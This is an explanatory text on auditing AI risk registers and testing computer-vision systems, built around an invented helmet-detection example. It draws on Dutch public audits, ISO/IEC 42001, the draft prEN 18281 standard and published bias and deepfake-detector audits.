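- Rating after controls: likelihood 2, severity 5, total 10
- Accepted by: managing director, 3 February 2026
- Next review: 3 August 2026

Site plans with measured distances would support this entry, as would a test sheet for every site and month with matching alerts in the system's log. The ratings also need support, so the auditor should ask what evidence justified lowering the likelihood from 4 to 2. The ratings are rankings, so a total of 10 doesn't mean half the danger of 20.

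Other records might contradict the entry. Suppose a site plan from May shows that the crane has moved to 35 metres from the nearest camera, and a customer complained in June that the system had missed someone there. Or suppose a test sheet records ten walks and ten alerts from one camera between 9.00 and 9.20. The auditor learned in the walkthrough that the software suppresses repeat alerts from the same camera for five minutes, so it could have sent at most five in that time, and the test can't have happened as recorded.

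### Design and operating effectiveness

A control is well designed if it would reduce the risk when people carry it out as written. Its operating effectiveness depends on whether they do so. Auditors normally look at the design first, because there is little point in checking whether staff follow a control that wouldn't reduce the risk.

The monthly walks show how design and operating effectiveness interact. Suppose the system catches only 80 per cent of bare heads in one lifting zone. If the walks are independent, the chance that it catches at least nine out of ten is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰, or about 38 per cent, so one month's test would often pass a bad site. The chance of passing six months in a row is only about 0.3 per cent, so the design is reasonable for a problem that can wait a few months. But if staff skip four of the six tests, the site has a 14 per cent chance of passing the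 remaining two. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor asks for the sheets from all 12 sites over six months. There should be 72, few enough to read them all.

A Dutch case that doesn't involve AI shows how far practice can lag behind design. In July 2025 the Dutch tax authority amended its guidelines so that staff could take better account of people's payments to other creditors when agreeing repayment plans for tax debts. It also changed the instructions and ran courses. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that these were the right steps on paper. The court then read 20 files. In 11 of them, staff had taken sufficient account of the other debts. In three, they had agreed a plan that didn't seem to fit the person's finances, without a clear explanation. In the other six, the court couldn't tell,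 because nobody had calculated or recorded what the person could afford.

Twenty files are too few to estimate a precise rate. If the court chose them at random, the true share of adequate files could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even that range shows that the new rules weren't yet working reliably, which a reader couldn't have learned from the guidelines alone.

### From the register to the system, and back

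Auditors test registers in two directions. In one, they pick an entry in the register and check that what it describes exists in the system. For instance, the helmet developer's risk register might include the control "Nobody changes a threshold without the safety lead's approval". The auditor asks a support employee to try changing a threshold on a spare camera without approval. If the settings page accepts the new value, the developer has given its staff an instruction but has nothing to enforce it. The auditor then compares the approval log, which lists a threshold of 0.6 for every site, with the actual settings, and finds 0.8 at four sites.

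Checking the entries in a register can't reveal what nobody recorded. To find omissions, the auditor has to start with something outside the register, such as a software release, a payment or a changed setting, and look for the matching entry. The auditor can also list the systems in use and ask for each one's approval. In July 2025, only 12 per cent of the IT systems that the Dutch justice ministry considered high-risk had security accreditation, according to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament. An auditor who examined only the accreditations on file might have found them all in order and missed the systems that had none.

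### An inventory of 14 systems and a bill for 17

Suppose a building firm that uses the fictional helmet system lists 14 AI systems in its inventory, while its billing records show 17 AI services. The auditor should match the two lists line by line, because the difference in totals does not prove that three systems are missing from the inventory.

Twelve systems appear on both. That leaves five on the bill that aren't in the inventory, and two in the inventory that aren't on the bill. The auditor looks into each:

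- One extra bill is for the helmet system, which two regional offices pay for separately.
- Another is for a scheduling tool that the supplier renamed. The inventory still has the old name, which also explains one of its two unmatched entries.
- The personnel department bought a program that ranks job applicants, using a company credit card.
- The supplier of the firm's meeting software switched on automatic transcription and began charging for it.
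- An experiment with drone footage ended in March, but the account is still open and still holds the footage.
- The inventory's other unmatched entry is a free model that runs on the firm's own computer, so there is no bill.

The firm has 17 systems, which matches the total on the bill, but the bill counts the helmet system twice and omits the free model. If the auditor had added three lines to the inventory just to make the totals agree, they might have added the wrong systems.

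The program that ranks applicants is the most serious omission. It affects people's chances of getting a job and would probably count as high-risk in the European Union, yet nobody at the firm has assessed it or taken responsibility for it. The auditor should also ask why it was missed. If purchases under a certain amount bypass the approval process, more programs will be missed, so the firm has to fix the process as well as the list. Even the reconciled total may be too low, since a free tool that nobody listed would appear in neither record. The auditor could look for such tools by checking network traffic and asking staff what they use.

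### Late entries and absent owners

An approval dated 3 February is poor evidence if someone typed it in November, a week before the auditors arrived. Most databases and shared documents keep an edit history that gives the real date. Even without one, auditors may be able to tell that the entry was backdated because it refers to a version that the developer released in June, or because it is numbered 41 when entries 40 and 42 both date from the autumn.

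Late entries can be honest, since people forget to record things. A note such as "decided 3 February, recorded 9 November" is truthful and useful, and the auditor can look for an email or minutes from February to confirm it. Backdating an entry, however, casts doubt on every other date in the register.

An auditor can quickly test ownership by calling the person the register names as a risk's owner and asking what the risk is, what they did about it last month and what would make them stop the system. Some named owners have left the company, and others didn't know they owned a risk until the auditor called. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets three criteria for ownership in hiring tools: the company must have a party accountable for the risk of discriminatory results, define that party's duties, and provide evidence that the party has carried them out. The accountable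 party must also have influence over changes to the product. In the helmet company, a head of site operations who can move cameras but can't make the engineers raise the 640-pixel limit can't deal with the cause of risk 7.

An owner who knows their role may also fail to pass on what they know. The National Audit Office points out that the people who own a model within a decision-making process are almost never its developers, and may not tell the developers what they need. The auditor can check for this by asking the owner and the developers for the system's three most important requirements and comparing their answers.

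### Incidents missing from the log

An empty incident log more often means that nobody recorded the incidents than that none happened. The auditor should find out what the company counts as an incident. If the helmet developer logs only software crashes, a worker the system missed will never appear in the log, however carefully staff follow the rules.

Auditors can also use outside records to find incidents missing from the developer's log. For example, the messaging company that carries the helmet alerts may have announced a four-hour outage on 11 June. If the log has no entry for that day, the auditor can count the alerts the developer marked as sent during the outage and ask how many arrived. Accident books on the building sites, refunds and support tickets may reveal other missing incidents.

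The auditor can also use the overlap between two sources to estimate roughly how many incidents are in neither. Suppose the log contains 20 incidents and the auditor finds 15 in the support tickets, six of which are also in the log. The log contains 40 per cent of the incidents in the tickets. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The two sources together contain 29, so about 21 are in neither. This assumes that an incident's presence in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. In practice serious incidents tend to appear in both, so the real total is probably higher than 50.

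### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Some companies have an outside body certify their AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which they direct their work with AI. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Under it, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. Most of the evidence that it has done these things comes from the registers.

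The standard has an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers, incident reporting and information for users. The organisation chooses the controls it needs, adds its own if necessary and justifies its choices, including any omissions, in a statement of applicability. If the helmet developer left out the supplier control because it writes its own software, a certification auditor could point out that it still relies on the messaging company, the labelling contractor and the public pretrained model.

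The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents, agree the scope and check that the organisation is ready, for example by confirming that it has done its internal audit. In stage 2, the full examination, they interview staff, watch them work and sample the records to see whether the management system operates as described. This stage resembles the tests above, but the criteria are the clauses of the standard and the organisation's own procedures.

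When the auditors find an unmet requirement, they report a nonconformity. One missing sheet out of the 72 monthly helmet tests would probably be a minor one. If nobody had run the tests at any site, it would probably be a major one, because that would raise doubt about whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The organisation has to fix both the problem and its cause. The certification body can't issue the certificate until it has checked the correction of every major nonconformity and accepted a plan for the minor ones.

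A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. Repeat visits are worthwhile because organisations slip back. The Algemene Rekenkamer found the Dutch tax authority's controls on software changes inadequate from 2020 to 2022 and considered the problem solved in 2023. By 2025, it had again found the controls deficient in both design and practice. The authority had 23 different processes for managing changes, and staff didn't always record their tests.

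Buyers can easily overestimate what a certificate proves. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could sell a helmet detector that misses one bare head in five, if it had assessed and accepted that risk through the proper process. The certificate also applies only to the scope printed on it. A scope of "development of computer-vision software at head office" may exclude the support desk, where staff change the thresholds. A certificate also doesn't replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for a high-risk system. A buyer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, then test the product separately.

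### Procedural and substantive review

A company can thus pass an audit of its procedures and still have a dangerous product. In a procedural review, the auditor checks whether people followed the rules, while in a substantive review the auditor checks whether the result was right. For risk 7, a procedural reviewer would check that staff ran the monthly walks and that the managing director signed the entry. A substantive reviewer would also ask whether ten walks are enough and whether anyone should accept the remaining danger to workers.

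The main objection to auditing registers is that it rewards paperwork. A careless company with a good compliance department may do better in an audit than a careful one that keeps few notes, and staff may spend more time updating the risk register than reducing the risks. Supporters of auditing share this worry. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of the most advanced developers could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

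However, tests of a model can't replace these audits, because much harm comes from what people do around a system. For example, a laboratory test of the helmet detector at a threshold of 0.6 wouldn't show that support staff had chosen a different threshold on site.

A Dutch criminal-records database provides a real and much graver example, also without AI. According to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, staff at the agency that runs it had repeatedly changed the name attached to a conviction, so that the sentence fell on someone other than the person named in the judgment. The agency kept no record of which cases it had altered. In 2017 it decided to stop and to put doubtful cases on a waiting list. The list had reached at least 867 cases by 2024, but nobody knows the full number. The justice minister has told parliament that people were detained in cases where the name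 was wrong. Testing how accurately the software stored and retrieved names would not have exposed this.

So the objection applies mainly to auditors who count entries. An auditor who compares the entries with bills, settings and complaints gives little credit for neat paperwork, and may well find the most discrepancies at the company with the fullest registers.

### What AI developers commit to

The distinction between procedure and substance matters especially for AI developers' safety frameworks, because laws such as Illinois's require auditors to check whether a developer follows its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted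 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many of the gaps therefore reflect a choice rather than a lack of known methods.

The companies scored poorly on the matters in this section. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. External audit was more common. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of its compliance, although SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for roughly annual outside reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report but would not judge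 whether its conclusions were right.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had published, which is closer to a test of design than of operating effectiveness. They acknowledge that a company with good private practices and a thin document could score lower than one with weaker practices and a fuller document. Companies can also fail to do what their documents say. The AI developer xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

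Commitments can also change between audits. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Anthropic's commitments have changed since the study too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, and made procedural promises such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that the company, unlike xAI, published extensive reasons for its changes.

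Anthropic's new policy has a section on external review of the company's Risk Reports. Because these reports present Anthropic's own argument about the dangers of its models, outside reviewers now have to consider whether that argument is sound as well as check procedure. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers the company selects. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the section, with rules on choosing reviewers, their access and the contents of a review. Outsiders can therefore question more of Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they can no longer hold the company to one important promise it used to make.

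### What Dutch auditors found in government

Public auditors have tested both procedure and substance, and they usually publish the results. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) compared nine algorithms, some simple and some complex, with a set of basic requirements that the court had developed the year before because the government had none. Three algorithms met all the requirements. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had hired outside parties to develop and manage their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of the two, the National Office for Identity Data, couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police didn't check their crime-forecasting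 system for bias.

Some algorithms used for important decisions passed the audit. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one of the three that passed decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The other two match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. The responsible state secretary took immediate action, but the court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The police stopped using the crime-forecasting system in December 2025 after their own evaluation. The Algorithm Register's public entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, lists the system's start and end dates and the time of the latest edit, so readers can see that someone updated the entry within two weeks of the end date.

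The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used, and only 5 per cent of them were in the public register. The organisations hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the systems met expectations. The court also saw an incentive not to classify systems as high-risk, because the full Dutch report explains that they then avoid the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. An auditor should therefore independently reclassify a sample of the low-risk entries.

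Like any inventory, the total of 433 may be incomplete. In a presentation about its method, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) says it asked the organisations for their lists and interviewed 11 of them, so systems they had forgotten are probably missing. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that progress with registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

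In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer published two more detailed audits. One covered the risk profiles Dutch customs uses to choose which shipments of strategic goods, such as military equipment, its officers should inspect. The audit checked how customs controlled 50 risks and found that customs met none of the standards for IT management, which cover areas such as access rights, change control and logging. If someone altered a profile, customs couldn't find out who had done it or when. Customs also couldn't explain whether the profiles were an effective way to choose inspections.

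The police did better with iTrechter, a system that searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns of suspicious behaviour. The Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 risks and found most of them well or partly controlled. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and the police may use it for no longer than a year. But the police hadn't carried out the data-protection assessment that the law requires, and they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. The Algemene Rekenkamer later told parliament that they hadn't explicitly justified the need for the personal data in about half the profiles examined.

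The court also studied what a motorway team did when the system flagged a car. Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up, and the team kept no record of the outcomes. The police could therefore show who had approved a profile, but not how many of its hits officers had followed up or how often they had been right to do so.

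## Reviewing a computer-vision system

A register can show who approved a system, but the auditor has to measure how often the system is right. For a computer-vision system, the auditor first defines the task and the conditions in which the system must work. The auditor then checks the ground truth (the labels taken as correct), chooses metrics and runs the tests. Next, the auditor breaks down the results by group and condition and examines the errors by eye. The order matters because even a careful calculation gives unreliable results if the labels are wrong.

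### The task and the conditions

Computer vision covers jobs that go wrong in quite different ways. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies numbered prEN 18288, lists 48 tasks, from classifying pictures to generating video. Five of the most common are:

| Task | What the system returns | A typical mistake | Common measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label for a whole image | Labels a bare head "helmet" | Precision and recall |
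| Detection | A box, a label and a score for each object | Misses a head, or boxes a bucket | Precision and recall after matching the boxes |
| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | Merges a yellow helmet with the crane behind it | Overlap between predicted and true areas |
| Tracking | One identity per object from frame to frame | Swaps two workers who cross paths | Share of correct links over time |
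| Face matching | A score for how alike two faces are | Names the wrong worker | False matches and missed matches |

Sales literature often implies a harder task than the system performs. For example, a brochure might describe a hypothetical helmet detector as able to "monitor each worker's compliance", which requires tracking workers across frames. If the system only detects heads in individual frames, ten alerts could come from ten workers without helmets or from one worker detected in ten frames.

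The conditions need the same precision. CEN and CENELEC give the example of detecting pedestrians from a car at night, in heavy rain and at speed, when blur and reflections make the model less accurate than on a clear day. For the helmet system, the auditor might test at three distances, in daylight and under floodlights, and in dry, wet and foggy weather. That makes 18 combinations, and 59 staged trials of each would total 1,062. Few clients will pay for that at every site, so the auditor should start with the combinations in which a bare head is most dangerous, such as a wet evening under the crane.

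### Checking the ground truth

Labelling errors distort test results most when the object to be detected is rare. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 heads, of which 200 are bare. If the labellers get every bare head right but mistake 1 per cent of the 9,800 helmeted heads for bare ones, they will mark 298 heads as bare. A perfect detector would find only 200 of those, or 67 per cent. It is worth having a second person recheck all 298, which would take an afternoon.

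The auditor should also ask how the developer chose the images to label. If the labellers saw only frames in which the detector had raised an alert, the test set contains no missed heads and the detector will appear to find every head.

IQT Labs, the laboratory of the investor In-Q-Tel, built SkyScan, which photographs aircraft and automatically labels the pictures using the radio signals that aircraft broadcast. In *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, Ashley, Brennen and colleagues describe ten attacks that they designed and carried out on the system, including faked aircraft and GPS signals. A faked signal could put the wrong label on a good photograph. They also examined whether biases in how SkyScan collects images could carry over to a model trained on them. For instance, an aircraft that broadcasts nothing would get no label. The audit team also came from IQT Labs, so this was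 a first-party audit.

### Precision, recall and the position of the box

Suppose the helmet system's test footage contains 200 bare heads, and the detector reports 230, of which 180 are correct. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 180 out of 230, or 78 per cent. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds, here 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. A site manager notices poor precision within a day because of the false alerts, but poor recall can go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

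Plain accuracy, the share of all heads that the system classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. If 2 per cent of heads are bare, a system that never sends an alert still classifies 98 per cent of all heads correctly.

The auditor also has to decide how close a predicted box must be to the true one to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 80 × 100, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000, or 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a hit if the cut-off is 0.5, but as two errors, a missed object and a false alarm, if the cut-off is 0.75.

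Under this rule, small position errors matter most for small objects. In the walkthrough, a head 20 metres away was 4 pixels wide after resizing. If the detector's 4-by-4 box is one pixel too far right and one too low, the boxes share 9 pixels and together cover 23. The IoU is then 0.39, which counts as a miss at either cut-off, even though the manager would still have received a useful alert. A low cut-off therefore suits the helmet system, while a robot that has to pick up the helmet needs a high one.

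Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. In prEN 18281, a companion draft on measurement, CEN and CENELEC (2026) define it as

AP = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

where *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are the precision and recall at the *n*th threshold. Suppose the footage contains four bare heads and the detector makes five reports which, from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Recall rises by 0.25 with each correct report, and the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 0.75. AP is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. The fourth head, which the detector never reports, adds nothing.

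Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing detectors in a laboratory. On a building site, though, a detector runs at one confidence threshold, and two detectors with the same AP can perform very differently at a threshold of 0.6. The auditor should ask for precision and recall at the threshold in use.

### What prEN 18281 requires

The CEN and CENELEC draft covers how to measure a vision system, but its scope includes no pass mark. It describes about 40 metrics and gives 15 of the 48 tasks their own clauses. Face analysis and deepfake detection are not among the 15, so an auditor of those systems would have to adapt rules written for other tasks.

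Users of the draft must ensure that every metric can be fully reproduced. For some metrics, they must also state a setting, such as the matching threshold in one tracking measure. Where some classes are much rarer than others, they must correct for the imbalance, for example by using balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. The camera that never sends an alert would then score 50 per cent instead of 98.

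Software must also guard against calculations with no valid answer, such as division by zero. An auditor who splits results by site and hour will find groups with no bare heads, for which recall is undefined. A program that records recall as 100 per cent for those groups would inflate the average.

CEN and CENELEC recommend that test data represent real operating conditions. They also warn that their metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and don't by themselves guarantee stable performance under other conditions. The helmet system's June score is weak evidence of how well it will work in December, when shifts start and end in the dark.

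The document is still a draft. It entered the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment, on 19 March 2026, and publication is scheduled for 3 March 2027 (CEN, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, took public comments from 10 April to 10 June (DIN, 2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July. One definition in the March text refers to "X key types of errors", with no number filled in.

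In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, under which they skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they apply this measure to prEN 18281, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

After the standard is published, the EU's Official Journal must also cite it before a provider that follows it can be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. On the current schedule, the citation would come at most nine months before the duties for the high-risk areas in Annex III apply. If a supplier already advertises compliance with "European Standard 18281", the claim can't be true because no such standard exists yet.

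### Moving the threshold

The invented helmet developer tests its detector on 2,000 bare heads at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Bare heads found | Recall | False alarms per site per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,940 | 97% | 25 |
| 0.6 | 1,900 | 95% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1,800 | 90% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1,640 | 82% | 1 |

If the building firm wants at least 95 per cent recall and at most ten false alarms per site per day, only a threshold of 0.6 will work. Support staff raised the threshold to 0.8 at four sites, so managers there get fewer alerts on their phones, but the system misses 3.6 times as many bare heads. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else protects the workers, and support staff should not make that decision.

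The developer should choose the threshold using images that are not in the final test set. If it tries 50 thresholds on the test images and reports the best result, it has partly fitted the system to those images.

Precision also depends on how common bare heads are. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of bare heads and wrongly flags 1 per cent of helmeted ones. In a test set of 10,000 heads where one in ten is bare, it makes 950 correct reports and 90 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent. On a well-run site where one head in 200 is bare, the same detector makes about 48 correct reports and 100 false ones among 10,000 heads, a precision of 32 per cent. Developers often add bare heads to a test set to measure recall more exactly, which is sensible, but the auditor then has to recalculate precision for the real site.

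In a one-to-one comparison, a face-matching system checks a face against a single photograph, as at a passport gate. In a one-to-many search, as when police scan a crowd, it compares each face with everyone in a database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the database that still return a candidate. At an FPIR of 0.1 per cent, a camera that scans 20,000 strangers produces about 20 false candidates. If two people who are in the database also walk past and the system finds both, 20 of its 22 alerts are wrong.

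At a fixed threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) usually rises with the size of the database, because a person who isn't in it is more likely to resemble someone who is. An auditor therefore can't apply a rate measured on 1,000 photographs to a search of a million.

### What an average hides

At the threshold of 0.6, the helmet detector found 1,900 of the 2,000 bare heads, or 95 per cent. It found 1,830 of the 1,900 in daytime footage, or 96 per cent, but only 70 of the 100 in night-time footage. If the firm looked only at the overall figure, it could accept a detector that misses 30 per cent of bare heads at night.

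With 100 heads, the 70 per cent is itself uncertain. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, in which *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 70 out of 100, the range is about 60 to 78 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 95 per cent, so the auditor can, without collecting more footage, report that the system fails at night.

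Overall recall depends on the mix of footage. Night-time heads make up 5 per cent of the test set, but if the firm did 30 per cent of its work after dark, recall would be 0.7 × 96.3 + 0.3 × 70, or about 88 per cent. A developer can raise overall recall by filming more sunny afternoons, even without intending to mislead.

Splitting the results further soon leaves few examples in each group. If the test includes ten workers in hoods at night and the detector finds seven, the recall is again 70 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. The auditor should report this as a gap in the evidence and ask for more footage. Testing many groups also increases the risk of false alarms. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests on groups that don't really differ, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. It is better to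 name the important groups beforehand and treat differences in any others as leads to follow up.

Results from video are less certain than the number of frames suggests. The 100 night-time heads might be ten workers filmed in ten frames each, and a detector that misses a worker in one frame will probably miss the same worker in the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per worker and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same worker's frames. If *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, so 100 frames contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 42 to 88 per cent. The detector still fails at night, but the auditor could no longer tell how badly.

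### Faults peculiar to images

Auditors should look for ordinary faults in a vision system before they look at attacks, though attacks attract a lot of research. Brennen and Ashley report in *AI Assurance* that IQT Labs and a law firm collected 169 AI failures covered in the news between 1988 and 2021, and that 95 per cent were unintentional. The true share of unintentional failures is probably lower, because successful attackers may avoid publicity.

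A new camera can make the detector less accurate, because it may have a wider lens, stronger sharpening or different colours that the detector did not see in training. A change in compression is easier to overlook, because someone can make it in a menu to save mobile data. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A head 12 pixels wide in the original frame is only one and a half blocks wide, so strong compression can wipe out the edge of a helmet. The auditor can test for this by saving the same lightly compressed frames at several compression settings and counting how many bare heads the detector finds at each. Since the scene and the labels stay the same, any difference comes from the compression.

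Many outdoor cameras switch to infrared at night and produce grey images. A detector that had learned to recognise helmets mainly by their yellow or orange colour would then miss many of them, which might explain the poor result at night. The auditor could check this by removing the colour from daytime frames and running the detector on them again.

Another fault is relying on a shortcut, something that often appears alongside the right answer. If most bare heads in the training images were beside the canteen, the detector may have learned to recognise the canteen. It would then do well on new images from the same sites but miss bare heads under the crane. An auditor can have people walk bare-headed in unusual places, or paste the same head onto different backgrounds and compare the scores.

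In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same two systems, it reached an AUC of 0.931, a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. They then ran an external validation, a test on data from an institution that had no part in the training. On X-rays from a third hospital system, the AUC fell to 0.815.

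Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from one training hospital and about 1 per cent of those from the other. Guessing "pneumonia" for every X-ray from the first hospital would have given an AUC of 0.861. A model could learn to do this. Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When they resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between the internal and external results disappeared.

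That study is several years old, and newer models may do better, but its method is still good for auditors. A buyer should ask for results from an institution that supplied no training data, as the helmet auditor asks for results from a thirteenth site. The external result had a wide interval, from 0.745 to 0.885, because the third hospital supplied fewer images and few of them showed pneumonia.

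Finally, tiny changes to an image can alter the output. When the helmet software shrinks a frame, every three pixels across become one. If the wind moves the camera by a single pixel, different pixels merge, and a head that scored 0.61 may score 0.58 and trigger no alert. The auditor can shift, brighten and slightly blur a few hundred frames, and report how often the decision changes. If it changes often, whether an alert is triggered depends partly on chance. The developer might fix this by averaging the score over several frames, but alerts would be slower.

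### Looking at the errors

After the calculations, the auditor should look at the pictures. Suppose the helmet detector missed 30 heads labelled as bare at night. Of these, 14 were more than 20 metres from the camera, 8 were in hoods, 5 were in front of a floodlight, and 3 were wrongly labelled because the people were wearing dark helmets. The firm can move cameras and lights, but the hoods probably need new training images. The auditor could not have identified either remedy from the 70 per cent figure alone.

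Removing the three wrong labels raises the result to 70 out of 97, or 72 per cent. This is fair only if the auditor checks the 70 successes just as carefully, because people tend to look for excuses among the failures, and correcting labels only there always makes the system look better. Checking the successes can also reveal shortcuts, such as a box placed on a worker's bright vest instead of the head.

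prEN 18281 covers only automated methods of evaluation, so an auditor who followed nothing else could skip this step.

### IQT Labs' audit of a deepfake detector

Several of these problems came up when IQT Labs audited FakeFinder between July and September 2021. FakeFinder estimates whether a video is a deepfake, meaning a video manipulated with AI. It combines six detection models, five of which were the top performers in a Facebook competition. According to Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, the competition received more than 35,000 models.

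Brennen and Ashley call this an internal audit, since their own colleagues had built FakeFinder. An outside law firm, BNH.AI, did an important part of the work by advising on the method for testing bias and running the tests, but that didn't make it a third-party audit. The auditors also reviewed the developers' own summaries of the models.

In their first finding, the auditors concluded that every fake in the training data was a "face swap", in which software puts one person's face on another's body. Users could not learn this from the documentation or the screen. According to Brennen, many of the competition's models were good at spotting face swaps but failed on other kinds of deepfake. A user who saw "not a deepfake" could easily have trusted a deepfake made by another method. The auditors found this problem by comparing the tool's name with its training data, and an accuracy score on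 face swaps would not have revealed it.

For the bias tests, BNH.AI used some of the competition's preview data, a set of roughly 5,000 videos according to slides from the Philadelphia Fed (2022). As an example of the concern about bias, the slides give a detector for intelligence agencies that works better for Biden than for Obama. Face swaps complicated the tests because the face and the body may belong to people of different races. The testers found no precedent for handling this, so they tested one model separately on faces and bodies and got similar results. They then tested a second model only on faces and did not test the other four.

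One test compared the rate at which a model detected fakes in each group with the rate in a control group. BNH.AI applied the four-fifths rule from US law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a cause for concern. In both models, only the ratio of South Asian to White faces fell below 0.8, and the auditors suspected that they had too few examples. This test did not measure false positives, the genuine videos that a model wrongly flags as fake. Brennen and Ashley report that one of the models had a false positive rate for East Asian faces that was 6.44 times the rate for White faces.

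The ratio of 644 per cent should be read with caution, because a few videos can change such a ratio greatly when errors are rare. An auditor should therefore also report the number of errors in each group. The finding was still strong enough to justify the auditors' advice to test the remaining models and reduce the bias before anyone relied on the tool.

More recent reviews have come from outside bodies. In 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI) finished evaluating face-recognition software from Corsight. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* reports, citing the company, that no biometrics developer had undergone the evaluation before. BSI examines the algorithms, models and datasets to check that they perform as the provider claims, so a buyer needs to read those claims as well as BSI's verdict.

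### Gathering faces to test for bias

Testing whether a system works equally well for different groups requires labeled pictures of people from each group. Collecting them creates a privacy risk, which falls most heavily on small minorities because a test needs a larger share of their members to reach the same certainty. People cannot change their faces after a leak, as they could a password. Some also object that a more accurate face-recognition system may be used more often against the groups it previously misidentified.

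The argument for collecting the images is that the system will process these people's faces anyway. Without a test, the first evidence that it fails for them will come from the people it has harmed. This argument is convincing for a system already in use or about to be, but much weaker if the system should not be deployed. An auditor should settle whether to deploy it before asking anyone for a photograph.

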